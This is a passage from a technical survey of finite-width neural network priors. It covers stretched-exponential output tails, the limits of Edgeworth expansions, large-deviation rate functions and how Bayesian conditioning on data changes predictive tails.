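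Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan compared both formulas with samples of 100 million random networks, for widths from 1 to 100 and up to three hidden layers, and the formulas matched the samples. The ReLU formula is slow to evaluate because its sum has $N^L$ terms. For three layers of 100 units, they discarded every term with a weight below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which left 208,243 of the million terms, and the computation still took 153 hours. The discarded terms have a combined weight of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is too small to matter in plots that stop at a density of 10⁻⁵, but the terms would have to be restored to compute much rarer events.

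The formulas also cover layers of unequal width, and a single narrow layer can make the output of an otherwise wide network strongly non-Gaussian. In one example, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan placed a narrow layer between two linear layers of 100 units, and the output looked more like that of a uniformly narrow network than that of a wide one. With two units in the middle layer, the excess kurtosis is 3.2, and the narrow layer on its own would give 3.0.

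### How depth changes the tail

The law for the far tail is older than the exact densities. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, showed that tails become heavier from layer to layer. For a network with L hidden layers, the tail probability of the output behaves like

$$P(|f|>z)\sim\exp\!\big(-c\,z^{2/(L+1)}\big),$$

up to factors that vary more slowly. With no hidden layer the power is 2 and the output is Gaussian. One hidden layer gives an exponential tail, two give a power of 2/3, and three a power of 1/2. Tails with a power below 1 are known as stretched exponentials.

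The power comes from multiplication. The output is roughly a product of L + 1 random magnitudes, one for each layer of weights, and each has a Gaussian tail. The most probable way to make the product reach z is to share the work equally, so that each magnitude is of order $z^{1/(L+1)}$. The cost of each is proportional to its square, $z^{2/(L+1)}$. For linear networks with unit output variance, the calculation also gives the constant:

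$$c=\frac{L+1}{2}\,N^{L/(L+1)} .$$

Width affects c but not the power of z. At any fixed depth, the law again takes over at around √N standard deviations.

Vladimirova and colleagues proved their result using moments. If $(\mathbb{E}|X|^m)^{1/m}$ grows like $m^\theta$, then the tail of X is bounded by one of the form $\exp(-x^{1/\theta})$, up to constants. They call such a variable *sub-Weibull* with tail parameter θ. A Gaussian has θ = 1/2 and an exponential variable has θ = 1. Multiplying by an independent Gaussian weight adds 1/2 to θ. Summing over the units of a layer preserves this increase because, as they showed, the units' powers never have negative covariance, so large terms do not tend to cancel. Each layer therefore adds 1/2, and the output has θ = (L + 1)/2.

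Showing that a tail is heavy requires a lower bound. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) adds one with the same power of z as the upper bound, valid at any finite width. The theorem also allows non-Gaussian weights. If the weights in layer l have tails like $\exp(-|w|^{\beta_l})$, the tail power β of the output satisfies $1/\beta=\sum_l 1/\beta_l$. Laplace weights, with $\beta_l=1$, give an output power of 1/(L + 1), half the Gaussian value.

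To illustrate the theorem, they drew a million random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of four units and plotted the tails so that the power appears as a slope. The slopes appeared to match lines drawn with the theoretical values, though they had shifted those lines by hand to fit. Because the layers are so narrow (N = 4), the law begins to hold at about 2σ, where a million draws leave plenty of data. At width 1,000, the same experiment would show almost only the nearly Gaussian part of the distribution.

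*Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) illustrates the effect with a 100-layer ReLU network, but the layers narrow steadily from 1,000 units to 10, so the example cannot separate the effect of depth from that of narrowing.

These tails are still much lighter than those of a power law, and all the moments are finite at any fixed width and depth. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* calls the same tails light. It uses the network's output distribution as a prior for an unknown vector with three or more components, observed once with Gaussian noise. The prior gives so little probability to large vectors that the resulting estimates shrink too far towards zero to achieve the smallest possible worst-case error.

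### Which activations have these tails?

The 2018 theorem requires the nonlinearity to grow linearly in at least one direction and at most linearly in the other. ReLU and its common variants ELU, PReLU and SELU meet this condition. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are bounded, so they do not.

Vogel (2024) explains in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* that linear growth of φ is the critical case. S is an average of squared activations, so its tail depends on whether the expectation $\mathbb{E}[e^{a\phi(u)^2}]$ is finite for Gaussian u. If φ grows more slowly than linearly, the expectation is finite for every a. For ReLU it is finite only for a below a threshold, so a single unit's contribution to S already has an exponential tail. If φ grows faster than linearly, the expectation is infinite for every positive a, and large values of S are even more common.

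With a bounded nonlinearity, S has a fixed maximum, so the output is a Gaussian of bounded variance and its tail decays at a Gaussian rate at any width and depth. The tail can still be much heavier than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. In a hyperbolic-tangent network with one hidden layer, no biases, $\sigma_w^2=1$ and hidden units of unit variance, S averages about 0.39 but can come arbitrarily close to 1. The far tail therefore decays like that of a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1.6 times the output's. The ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one grows without limit here too, though for wide networks only at extreme distances. The sign function is an exception, because it makes S constant.

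### Why no finite order captures the tail

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan use the exact densities to establish a limit on Edgeworth expansions. Truncated at any order, such an expansion has the form

$$p_{\text{trunc}}(z)=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[1+P(z^2)\big],$$

where P is a polynomial. More terms raise the degree of P, but no polynomial can offset the factor $e^{-z^2/2}$ far from zero. The true density falls only like $\exp(-c|z|^{2/(L+1)})$, so at any fixed width the ratio of the true density to the truncated one goes to infinity as z grows. They call the heavy tail "an essentially non-perturbative effect", one that no finite number of correction terms reproduces.

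Moments show the gap in numbers. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the true moment of order 2k is the Gaussian moment multiplied by

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\Big(1+\frac{2j}{N}\Big),$$

while the first Edgeworth correction multiplies it by 1 + k(k − 1)/N. At N = 100 the two factors are 2.3 and 1.9 for the 20th moment, and 29.5 and 4.8 for the 40th. High moments depend on the tail, so they are where the approximation fails first.

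For a linear or ReLU network with two or more hidden layers, even the complete list of cumulants at a given width does not determine the output distribution. By Krein's criterion, a density that decays as slowly as $\exp(-|z|^{2/3})$ shares all its moments, and therefore all its cumulants, with other distributions.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan plotted the exact density of linear networks alongside the first Edgeworth correction, for one to three hidden layers of 10, 50 or 100 units and outputs up to 5σ. The corrected density fell below the exact one in the tail, and the gap widened with depth. The gap is much smaller in wider networks. With one hidden layer of width 10, the exact density at 5σ is 43 times the Gaussian one, while the corrected density is 13 times the Gaussian one. At width 100, these factors are 2.5 and 2.2.

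The argument concerns what happens as z grows at a fixed width. It is compatible with Celli's theorem, which bounds only the absolute error as the width grows at a fixed order of the expansion. The argument does not determine how far into the tail a given truncation becomes inaccurate.

### When depth grows in proportion to width

The tail law and the Gaussian limit both take the depth as fixed. If depth and width grow together at a constant ratio γ = L/N, the output of a ReLU network has a different limit, because log S is a sum of L independent terms. Each has a mean of about −5/(2N) and a variance of about 5/N. By the central limit theorem, log S approaches a Gaussian with mean −5γ/2 and variance 5γ. S itself is then log-normal, and the output is a Gaussian with a log-normal scale. Its even moments are

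$$\mathbb{E}[f^{2k}]\to(2k-1)!!\;e^{\frac52\gamma k(k-1)} .$$

For k = 2 this is $3e^{5L/N}$, the limit of the kurtosis without subtracting the Gaussian value of 3. For linear networks, the 5 is replaced by 2 throughout.

Noci and colleagues obtained the same limit from the moments of the exact density. They proved that the moments converge, but could not conclude that the distributions do, because they knew of no result on whether moments determine this mixture. By Krein's criterion, the moments do not determine it. The central limit argument does prove that the distributions converge, because it works with the distribution of S directly.

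They also considered other rates of growth. If depth grows more slowly than width, the output becomes Gaussian. If it grows faster, the fourth and all higher even moments diverge, although the variance stays at 1. This happens because the median of S is about $e^{-5L/(2N)}$, which goes to zero as L/N increases. Most networks then have outputs close to zero, and a few with very large outputs account for nearly all of the variance.

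To test the limit at finite size, Noci and colleagues fixed the width at 100 and increased the depth from 1 to 50 layers of weights. At each depth they compared 10,000 sampled outputs with the log-normal mixture and with a Gaussian. The samples moved away from the Gaussian as depth increased but stayed very close to the mixture. At 50 layers of weights (49 hidden layers), the exact kurtosis is 32.8 and the mixture's is 34.8.

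The fit extends into the moderate tail, where about 0.9 per cent of the mixture's outputs lie beyond 4σ. This is roughly 140 times the Gaussian value, so 10,000 draws contain about 90 such outputs.

Far enough into the tail, the mixture also fails, because it overstates the probability of extreme outputs. Its tail falls roughly like $\exp(-a(\log z)^2)$ for some constant $a$, which is slower than the stretched-exponential tail of any finite network. A truncated Edgeworth expansion instead understates the probability. For a linear network with 50 hidden layers of 100 units, the mixture's 20th moment is about 14 times too large.

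## How far into the tail does the correction hold?

Celli's bound applies as width grows, while Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's argument applies as outputs grow. In practice, both the width $N$ and the threshold $z$ are finite, and the error depends on their relative size. With one hidden layer, the first correction is reliable up to order $N^{1/4}$ standard deviations, and the asymptotic tail law applies only from order $N^{1/2}$. Large-deviation theory covers the wide range between them.

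### Where the correction stops being small

Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z. Integrating the corrected density over both tails gives

$$P(|f|>z)\approx 2Q(z)\left[1+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(z^3-3z)\,\frac{p_1(z)}{Q(z)}\right].$$

Far from the centre, $p_1(z)/Q(z)$ is close to $z$, so the bracket is roughly $1+\kappa_4z^4/24$. The correction is as large as the Gaussian probability when $\kappa_4z^4=24$. This happens at $z\approx(4N)^{1/4}$ for one linear hidden layer, where $\kappa_4=6/N$, and at $z\approx(8N/5)^{1/4}$ for one ReLU layer, where $\kappa_4=15/N$.

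| Width, one ReLU layer | Crossover | Gaussian probability beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6σ | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 6.3σ | 1 in 4 billion |
| 10,000 | 11.2σ | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

With the full bracket, the first two crossovers are slightly further out, at 3.7σ and 6.4σ. The crossover distance grows as the fourth root of the width, so doubling the distance requires a network sixteen times as wide. That doubling lowers the tail probability at the crossover by much more than a factor of two, because the Gaussian tail falls so steeply.

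Added depth offsets this gain. With L ReLU layers, $\kappa_4$ is about 15L/N, so N/L replaces N in the formula, and ten layers of 1,000 units have the same crossover as one layer of 100. Deep hyperbolic-tangent networks at their stable setting have a smaller excess kurtosis, about 2L/N, so their crossover is farther out, at $(12N/L)^{1/4}$, or 5.9σ when N/L is 100.

### One linear layer in numbers

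The linear example has a known exact distribution, so we can check the correction at any threshold. The figures below are a direct calculation, not a published result. The exact tail is the Gaussian tail averaged over the chi-squared distribution of S, $\mathbb{E}[2Q(z/\sqrt S)]$, evaluated numerically. The last three columns are multiples of the Gaussian probability.

| Width | Threshold | Gaussian probability | Exact tail | First correction | With sixth and eighth Hermite terms |
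|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3σ | 0.0027 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 4σ | 0.000063 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 5σ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6σ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 10σ | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 180,000 | 25 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 6σ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 8σ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

At width 100, the first correction is 3 per cent too low at 4σ and less than half the true value at 6σ. Its relative error is roughly $\tfrac12(\kappa_4z^4/24)^2$ as long as the error is small. This error shrinks like 1/N² at fixed z, consistent with the total-variation theorems, and grows like z⁸ at fixed N, consistent with the failure in the far tail.

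The calculation also shows that the total-variation bounds are conservative. At the one-in-a-million threshold of 4.9σ, a linear layer needs about 150 units for the first correction to be within 10 per cent of the true tail probability. A ReLU layer needs roughly 400 because its fourth cumulant is 2.5 times as large. The 1/N² bound would guarantee the same accuracy only at widths of about 3,200 or more, even if its constant were 1.

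For one ReLU layer of 1,000 units, the exact tail at 6σ is 1.98 times the Gaussian tail, and the first correction gives 1.76 times. For a linear layer of the same width, the factors are 1.34 and 1.30, so the choice of activation affects the tail more here than the error in the correction does.

### The rate function of the linear example

Beyond the crossover, the natural unit of distance is √N. With z = x√N, the trade-off between a large Z and a large S gives a rate function, the exponent per unit of width, that depends only on x:

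$$I(x)=\inf_{s>0}\left[\frac{x^2}{2s}+\tfrac12(s-1-\log s)\right].$$

The second term, the cost of an atypical S, comes from Cramér's theorem on averages of independent variables. The theorem takes the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G^2}]$ for a standard Gaussian G, which is $-\tfrac12\log(1-2\lambda)$, and computes its Legendre transform:

$$\sup_\lambda\left[\lambda s+\tfrac12\log(1-2\lambda)\right]=\tfrac12(s-1-\log s).$$

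The supremum is at $\lambda=\tfrac12(1-1/s)$. Substituting the minimising value, $s=\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{1+4x^2})$, into I(x) gives a short closed form, equivalent to a longer one in Papagiannouli and colleagues:

$$I(x)=s-1-\tfrac12\log s .$$

For small x the rate function has the expansion

$$I(x)=\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{x^4}{4}+\frac{x^6}{3}-\dots,\qquad N\,I\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt N}\right)=\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac{z^4}{4N}+\frac{z^6}{3N^2}-\dots$$

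The leading term is the Gaussian exponent, and the next is the finite-width correction, since $\kappa_4z^4/24=z^4/(4N)$ for this network. The same function also gives the exponential tail, because I(x) is close to |x| for large x.

Multiplying the Gaussian tail by $e^{z^2/2-NI}$ gives a usable approximation at every threshold in the table. At width 100 the factor is 1.7 at 4σ, 9.8 at 6σ and 210,000 at 10σ, which is 7 to 19 per cent above the exact values. At width 1,000 the factor is 3 per cent too high at 8σ.

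### Why further Hermite terms help so little

The correction appears as a factor of $e^{z^4/4N}$. The Edgeworth expansion replaces this exponential with its power series, and the first correction keeps only $1+z^4/4N$. A fixed number of terms approximates an exponential well only while the exponent is moderate, so extra Hermite polynomials extend the range by a constant factor but leave its scale at $N^{1/4}$. At width 100, adding the sixth and eighth polynomials raises the estimate at 6σ from 4.0 to 7.4, against a true value of 8.8. At 10σ the estimate is still about 600 times too small.

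The correction holds further into the tail if it is kept in the exponent. The first neglected term is then $z^6/3N^2$, which becomes important only at distances of order $N^{1/3}$. Including that term moves the limit to $N^{3/8}$, and further terms bring the limit closer to $N^{1/2}$. For the linear layer of 1,000 units at 8σ, the exponential of the first term gives 2.8 and that of the first two gives 2.55, while the exact factor is 2.5. The series in the exponent converges only for |x| < ½, or z below √N/2, so the closed form is needed beyond that point.

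With one hidden layer, this can be proved. The output is a sum of N independent terms with exponential tails, and Cramér's classical expansion shows that the ratio of the true tail to $2Q(z)\,e^{z^2/2-NI}$ approaches 1 when z is much smaller than √N. No result this sharp is known for deep networks.

### Large deviations for deep networks

Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, proved a general version in January. Depth is fixed, the hidden layers widen at least in proportion to N, and the weights are Gaussian. The nonlinearity must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, so the theorem includes ReLU. The network's output divided by √N then satisfies a large deviation principle at speed N. For a well-behaved event B this means

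$$\frac1N\log P\big(f/\sqrt N\in B\big)\;\longrightarrow\;-\inf_{g\in B}I(g).$$

As before, the rate function I is the minimum, over kernels, of the output's rate function given the kernel plus the kernel's own rate function. The proof builds the kernel's rate function layer by layer, adding a term at each layer for producing that kernel from the one below.

Vogel had already covered activations of linear growth at finitely many inputs, but one step in that proof fails in general. The newer paper supplies an argument for that step and extends the principle to the whole random function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The principle therefore applies to events that involve infinitely many inputs, such as the output exceeding x√N somewhere in a region. By the theorem, the exponent for this event is the smallest of the exponents at the individual inputs.

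The theorem does not determine factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially in N. It also gives no error bound at a given width, so the close agreement at width 100 in the linear example is a numerical finding that may not hold for other networks.

Deep linear networks again have explicit formulas. Papagiannouli and colleagues show that, with unit output variance, the cost of S = s after L hidden layers is

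$$\frac L2\left(s^{1/L}-\log s^{1/L}-1\right),$$

which is L times the one-layer cost of a factor $s^{1/L}$. The resulting output rate begins $x^2/2-Lx^4/4$, which matches the linear-in-depth growth of the fourth cumulant, and ends in the stretched-exponential law.

Papagiannouli and colleagues also tested the theory on ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. They drew ten million networks at each width, estimated the tail probabilities and divided their negative logarithms by the width. The results approached the theoretical rate as the width grew. But ten million draws cannot resolve probabilities much below 10⁻⁷, so the test only covers rates below about 0.06 at width 256. At that limit, the true exponent for a ReLU network without biases is only about an eighth below the Gaussian one. The narrower networks reach larger rates, but the limit theorem is less accurate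 for them.

### Moderate deviations and a possible misreading

An earlier paper, *Large and Moderate Deviations for Gaussian Neural Networks* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi, 2026), covers thresholds t that grow with N but more slowly than √N. For these thresholds, the logarithm of the tail probability, divided by t²/2, approaches −1, as it does for the limiting Gaussian. The theorem holds for bounded continuous nonlinearities at any finite set of inputs, and for ReLU at a single input.

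The theorem concerns only the leading term of the logarithm, so it doesn't show that the Gaussian tail is accurate all the way to √N. For one linear layer of 10,000 units and a threshold of z = 20 standard deviations, a fifth of √N, the Gaussian exponent is 200 and the large-deviation exponent is 196.2. The exponents differ by only 2 per cent, but the true probability is about 44 times the Gaussian one. In general, the relative change in the exponent is small whenever z is well below √N, but the probabilities agree only if z is well below $N^{1/4}$.

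Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi note that the classical theory of cumulants might also yield moderate-deviation estimates. This would require explicit constants in the bounds on the network's cumulants, but existing results give only the order in N. Until those constants are known, estimates of the crossover for deep nonlinear networks rely on the fourth cumulant and on analogy with the solvable cases.

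For ReLU at one input, the same paper derives the cost of S in closed form. If a unit's input has variance q, the logarithm that enters Cramér's theorem is

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta\,\phi(u)^2}\big]=\log\tfrac12\Big((1-2\eta q)^{-1/2}+1\Big),\qquad \eta<\frac1{2q},$$

and its Legendre transform follows from the solution of a cubic equation. The 1 in the bracket represents the half of the draws in which the unit is off. The cost of having no activity at all is log 2 per unit, because every unit in the layer must then be off, which has probability $2^{-N}$. Large values of S have a cost that grows linearly. For one ReLU layer with unit output variance, the output rate therefore ends like $|x|/\sqrt2$, compared with |x| for a linear layer.

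### The ranges together

The calculations above give the following ranges for one linear hidden layer. "Adequate" means within 10 per cent of the exact tail probability, except in the last row.

| Description of the tail | Scale | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian adequate | below $N^{1/4}$ | up to 2.8σ | up to 4.6σ |
| First correction adequate | about $N^{1/4}$ | up to 4.5σ | up to 7.2σ |
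| Large deviations needed | from $N^{1/4}$ to several times $N^{1/2}$ | 4.5σ to 47σ | 7.2σ to 150σ |
| Asymptotic exponential law | several times $N^{1/2}$ | beyond 47σ | beyond 150σ |

The last boundary is where the tail's local rate of decay reaches 90 per cent of its limiting value, √N. At √N standard deviations the rate has reached only 62 per cent, so the tail approaches the exponential law very slowly. At width 100 the boundary is at about 47σ, and the probability of a draw beyond it is around 10⁻¹⁴⁹, too small for any application to encounter one.

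In practice, the boundary that matters is the one at $N^{1/4}$. At width 100, events at this boundary have a probability of about one in 70,000, so they are common in a large sample of networks. At width 1,000, the probability is about one in a trillion. A ReLU layer must be about 2.5 times as wide to have the same first two boundaries, and L layers must be about L times as wide.

### Convolutional and trained networks

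The theorems so far assume fully connected layers. *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, March 2026) extends them to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Such a layer computes many feature maps, or channels, and the number of channels replaces N. Depth, image size and the number of inputs stay fixed as the number of channels grows. The nonlinearity and any pooling, padding or stride must together grow at most linearly, a slightly weaker requirement than the Lipschitz condition.

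Given the lower layers, the outputs of a convolutional network are again Gaussian with a random covariance. Bassetti and colleagues prove large deviation principles for this covariance and for the output divided by √N, and also treat the covariance after conditioning on finitely many observations. Image size affects only the rate function, which involves a nested minimisation over covariances between positions as well as inputs, so finding the crossover for a particular architecture would take a separate calculation. Macci and colleagues suggest further extensions of their own method to residual and attention-based networks.

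These proofs do not cover networks trained by gradient descent. They all assume that the output weights are independent Gaussians given the lower layers, but training makes those weights depend on the data and on the rest of the network. In their January paper, Macci and colleagues call large deviations for training dynamics largely open. Vogel cites an analysis of stochastic gradient descent with one hidden layer and considers the problem tractable only in that case.

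## What happens to the tails after conditioning on data?

Bayesian conditioning is easier to analyse than gradient descent because it only reweights the networks in the prior. Data that reveal the overall scale of the outputs remove most of the excess kurtosis. When there are as many observations as hidden units, finite width mainly changes the predictive variance. An error in that variance can affect tail probabilities far more than the remaining kurtosis does.

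### A reweighted mixture of Gaussian processes

For given lower layers, a network with Gaussian output weights is a Gaussian process with some covariance matrix S, which covers the training inputs and the new input x\*. The regression formulas from the infinite-width case then apply with S in place of the kernel, and give a mean $\mu_S$ and a variance $v_S$. Averaging over the lower layers gives the posterior predictive distribution:

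$$p(f^*\mid D)=\int \mathcal N(f^*\mid\mu_S,v_S)\;p(S\mid D)\,dS,\qquad p(S\mid D)\propto p(S)\;\mathcal N(\mathbf t\mid 0,\;S_D+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I),$$

where $S_D$ is the block of S for the training inputs. The last factor is the marginal likelihood, which measures how well a kernel explains the labels. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf t^{\top}(S_D+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I)^{-1}\mathbf t-\tfrac12\log\det(S_D+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I).$$

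The first term penalises kernels too small to produce labels of the observed size, and the second penalises kernels that are larger than necessary.

The components of the mixture all have mean zero before conditioning, but afterwards their means can differ as well as their variances. The predictive distribution can then be skewed or have several peaks, and its excess kurtosis can be negative, unlike the prior's.

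In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) made this mixture explicit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They drew 200,000 sets of hidden weights from a Gaussian and treated them as the only possible ones, which turned the integral into a finite sum they could evaluate exactly. Some of the resulting predictive distributions had several peaks. With 10-dimensional inputs, up to 98 per cent of the sets had a posterior probability above one in a million, but with higher-dimensional inputs and about as many observations as hidden units, often only one set did.

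They acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the peaks. A single candidate may also dominate only because the sample is finite, since the number of candidates needed to cover the weight space grows with the amount of data.

### Learning the scale

A network with one linear hidden layer and no biases shows how data thin the tail. If we fix the output weights rather than the hidden weights, the network is a Gaussian process with covariance qK, where K is the infinite-width kernel and q is the squared length of the output weight vector, scaled to have mean 1. Under the prior, q has the distribution $\chi^2_N/N$. All of the network's non-Gaussianity comes from the randomness of q.

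Suppose the data are n noiseless observations. The posterior mean $\mathbf k_*^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf t$ does not depend on q, and the variance is q times the Gaussian-process variance v. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(q\mid D)\propto q^{(N-n)/2-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{Nq}{2}-\frac{a}{2q}\Big),\qquad a=\mathbf t^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf t .$$

The number a measures the size of the labels relative to what the kernel predicts, and it averages n if the labels come from the Gaussian process. For large N, the posterior concentrates around

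$$q^*=\frac{N-n+\sqrt{(N-n)^2+4Na}}{2N},\qquad\text{with relative variance}\quad\frac{2}{\sqrt{(N-n)^2+4Na}} .$$

If a = n, then q\* = 1 and the relative variance is 2/(N + n). The excess kurtosis of the prediction is three times this, so conditioning on the data lowers it from 6/N to about 6/(N + n). With L linear layers, the excess kurtosis after conditioning is about 6/(n + N/L), so it depends mainly on the number of data points once n exceeds N/L.

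The table gives results for one linear layer of 100 units, with a = n and distances in posterior standard deviations. These figures come from a direct calculation, not a published result.

| Observations | Excess kurtosis | Tail beyond 6σ, relative to Gaussian | Exponential law takes over around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 8.8 | 10σ |
| 100 | 0.030 | 3.7 | 20σ |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 110σ |

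Conditioning does not change the exponential form of the far tail. Averaging over q gives a predictive density proportional to

$$(a+y^2)^{(N-n-1)/4}\,K_{(N-n-1)/2}\big(\sqrt{N(a+y^2)}\big),\qquad y=\frac{f^*-\mu}{\sqrt v},$$

where K with a subscript is again the modified Bessel function. For very large |y| this falls like $e^{-\sqrt N|y|}$, at the same rate as the prior. More data postpone this regime from a distance of order √N to one of order (N + n)/√N.

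For other networks, a simple inequality limits how heavy the posterior tail can be. If the likelihood has a finite maximum, then

$$P(|f^*|>z\mid D)\le M\,P(|f^*|>z),\qquad M=\frac{\text{maximum likelihood}}{\text{average likelihood under the prior}} .$$

For a fixed dataset, M is a constant, so the posterior tail cannot decay more slowly than the prior's. But M can be huge, so the bound allows the posterior tail probability at any given threshold to be much larger than the prior's.

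### What the data leave undetermined

Learning the scale q from data still leaves uncertainty about the output. If x\* is orthogonal to every training input of a linear network, then **k**\* is zero and the posterior variance at x\* is q times the full prior variance. The prediction there is as uncertain as under a prior with a known scale, though closer to Gaussian than before conditioning. Noise makes the labels less informative about q, because only combinations of labels whose kernel variance exceeds the noise variance help to estimate it.

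In a nonlinear network, the scale can remain unknown in some regions. For example, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single number x as its input, units with a positive incoming weight are active only for x > 0, and those with a negative one only for x < 0. For positive x, the output is x·f(1), so even unlimited observations at positive inputs reveal only f(1). They provide almost no information about the units that produce f(−1), so the excess kurtosis of f(−1) stays close to its prior value of 15/N.

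The only link between the two sides is the number of units on each. An unusually large f(1) suggests that more units are active on the positive side, which leaves fewer for the negative side. At N = 100, observing f(1) three standard deviations from zero lowers the variance of f(−1) by about 4 per cent.

Fisher and Marzouk also looked for solutions that fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. They constructed 1,000 sets of hidden weights with nearly optimal marginal likelihood and gave them equal prior probability. The predictions at new inputs differed, and the predictive variance did not shrink as width, input dimension and dataset size grew in proportion. They used the labels to construct these weights, so the experiment shows that such solutions exist but does not measure how much probability an ordinary Gaussian prior would assign to them.

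### The posterior at order 1/N

Yaida derived the first corrections to the posterior mean and variance from a log-density with a fourth-order term. This form makes it difficult to integrate out unobserved outputs. The differential form of the Edgeworth prior that Lu uses in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* avoids the difficulty. Integrating by parts moves the derivatives from the unobserved function values to the labels, and the posterior becomes

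$$p(f^*\mid D)\approx\frac{1}{p(D)}\Big(1+\tfrac1{24}\sum V_{ijkl}\,\partial_i\partial_j\partial_k\partial_l\Big)\,\mathcal N\big((f^*,\mathbf t)\mid 0,\hat{\mathbf K}\big).$$

Here V contains the joint fourth cumulants of the outputs, the derivatives act on f\* and the labels, and $\hat{\mathbf K}$ is their joint covariance, including label noise.

Lu's example is a network with one hidden layer of N cosine units, Gaussian frequencies and random phases. It has outputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ at two inputs, each with variance 1, and their correlation is c. After a noiseless observation of $z_2$, the mean of $z_1$ is $cz_2$, as for the Gaussian process, but the variance is

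$$\mathrm{Var}[z_1\mid z_2]=(1-c^2)\left[1+\frac{4(2-c^2)(z_2^2-1)}{16N+z_2^4-6z_2^2+3}\right].$$

The published formula omits part of a fourth cumulant, namely the variance of the cosine of the two inputs' phase difference. Including this term adds $(1-c^2)^2/N$ to the joint cumulant of $z_1,z_1,z_2,z_2$ and changes the factor $2-c^2$ to $4-3c^2$. For N = 100 and c = 0.5, the change from the Gaussian-process variance is as follows.

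| Observed $z_2$ | Published formula | With the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4% | −0.8% |
| 3 | +3.4% | +6.4% |
| 5 | +8.1% | +15.0% |

In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variance would be 0.75 after any of the three observations. The finite network's variance depends on the observed value because a large $z_2$ is evidence for a large random covariance, which also applies to $z_1$. Lu considers it a shortcoming for modelling that the Gaussian process's variance lacks this dependence. Practitioners often get a similar dependence without a finite network by fitting the kernel's scale to the labels.

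We can check the expansion on the linear layer. With 100 units, an observation of 3 raises the exact posterior variance by 7.5 per cent, and the layer's first-order formula gives 7.4 per cent. For an observation of 5, the exact increase is 20 per cent, but the formula gives only 11 per cent. The cosine network has a quarter of the linear layer's excess kurtosis, so its formula should remain accurate for somewhat larger observations.

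With noisy labels, the mean changes too. A large observation suggests a large prior variance, so the posterior should pull the prediction less strongly towards zero. The paper prints the correction to the mean with the opposite sign, but differentiating its formula for p(D) gives the sign expected from this reasoning. The effect is small, with the mean rising by about 0.6 per cent for noise of variance 1, N = 100 and an observation of 5.

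### Fixed data and growing width

For a fixed dataset, the theorem of Hron and colleagues follows almost directly from convergence of the prior, because conditioning only reweights the prior by the likelihood. If the likelihood is a bounded continuous function of the outputs and its average under the limiting prior is positive, the posterior also converges in distribution. Convergence of the predictive mean and variance also requires the corresponding prior expectations to converge, because the mean and variance depend on averages of unbounded functions.

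Hron and colleagues checked the result by rejection sampling. They drew networks with three hidden layers from the prior and accepted each with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by the maximum likelihood. This produces exact posterior samples but is practical only for tiny datasets. Of two million networks, they accepted 3,187 at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. The mean and covariance approached the Gaussian-process values as width grew. The check produced too few accepted samples to test the far tail.

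Celli gives a rate for this convergence. Replacing the prior with an Edgeworth expansion whose error is of order $N^{-m}$ changes the posterior by at most a constant times $N^{-m}$ in total variation. This bound requires invertible kernel matrices and a bounded, continuous likelihood with a positive average under the Gaussian limit. For a Gaussian likelihood, Celli writes the approximate posterior as the Gaussian-process posterior multiplied by a polynomial and rescaled. The approximate posterior therefore has the same defect in the far tail as the truncated prior.

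The constant does not depend on the width but depends on the dataset. The constant in Celli's bound for the prior depends on the number of inputs and on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which approaches zero when two inputs nearly coincide. Conditioning makes the bound worse, because dividing by the average likelihood can multiply an error in the prior by a factor of order M.

In the rejection sampling experiment, M is the reciprocal of the acceptance rate, about 230 at width 1,000. M grows exponentially with the number of informative observations. For independent outputs of variance 1, noise of variance 0.01 and labels of typical size, each observation multiplies M by about 17, so ten observations bring it above a trillion. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but bounds of this kind give no useful guarantee when the dataset grows along with the width.

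### As many observations as hidden units

Real datasets are often at least as large as the width. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, studied the proportional regime, in which n and N go to infinity together at a fixed ratio α = n/N. For one nonlinear hidden layer with unit kernel scale, they approximate the characteristic function of the prior outputs by

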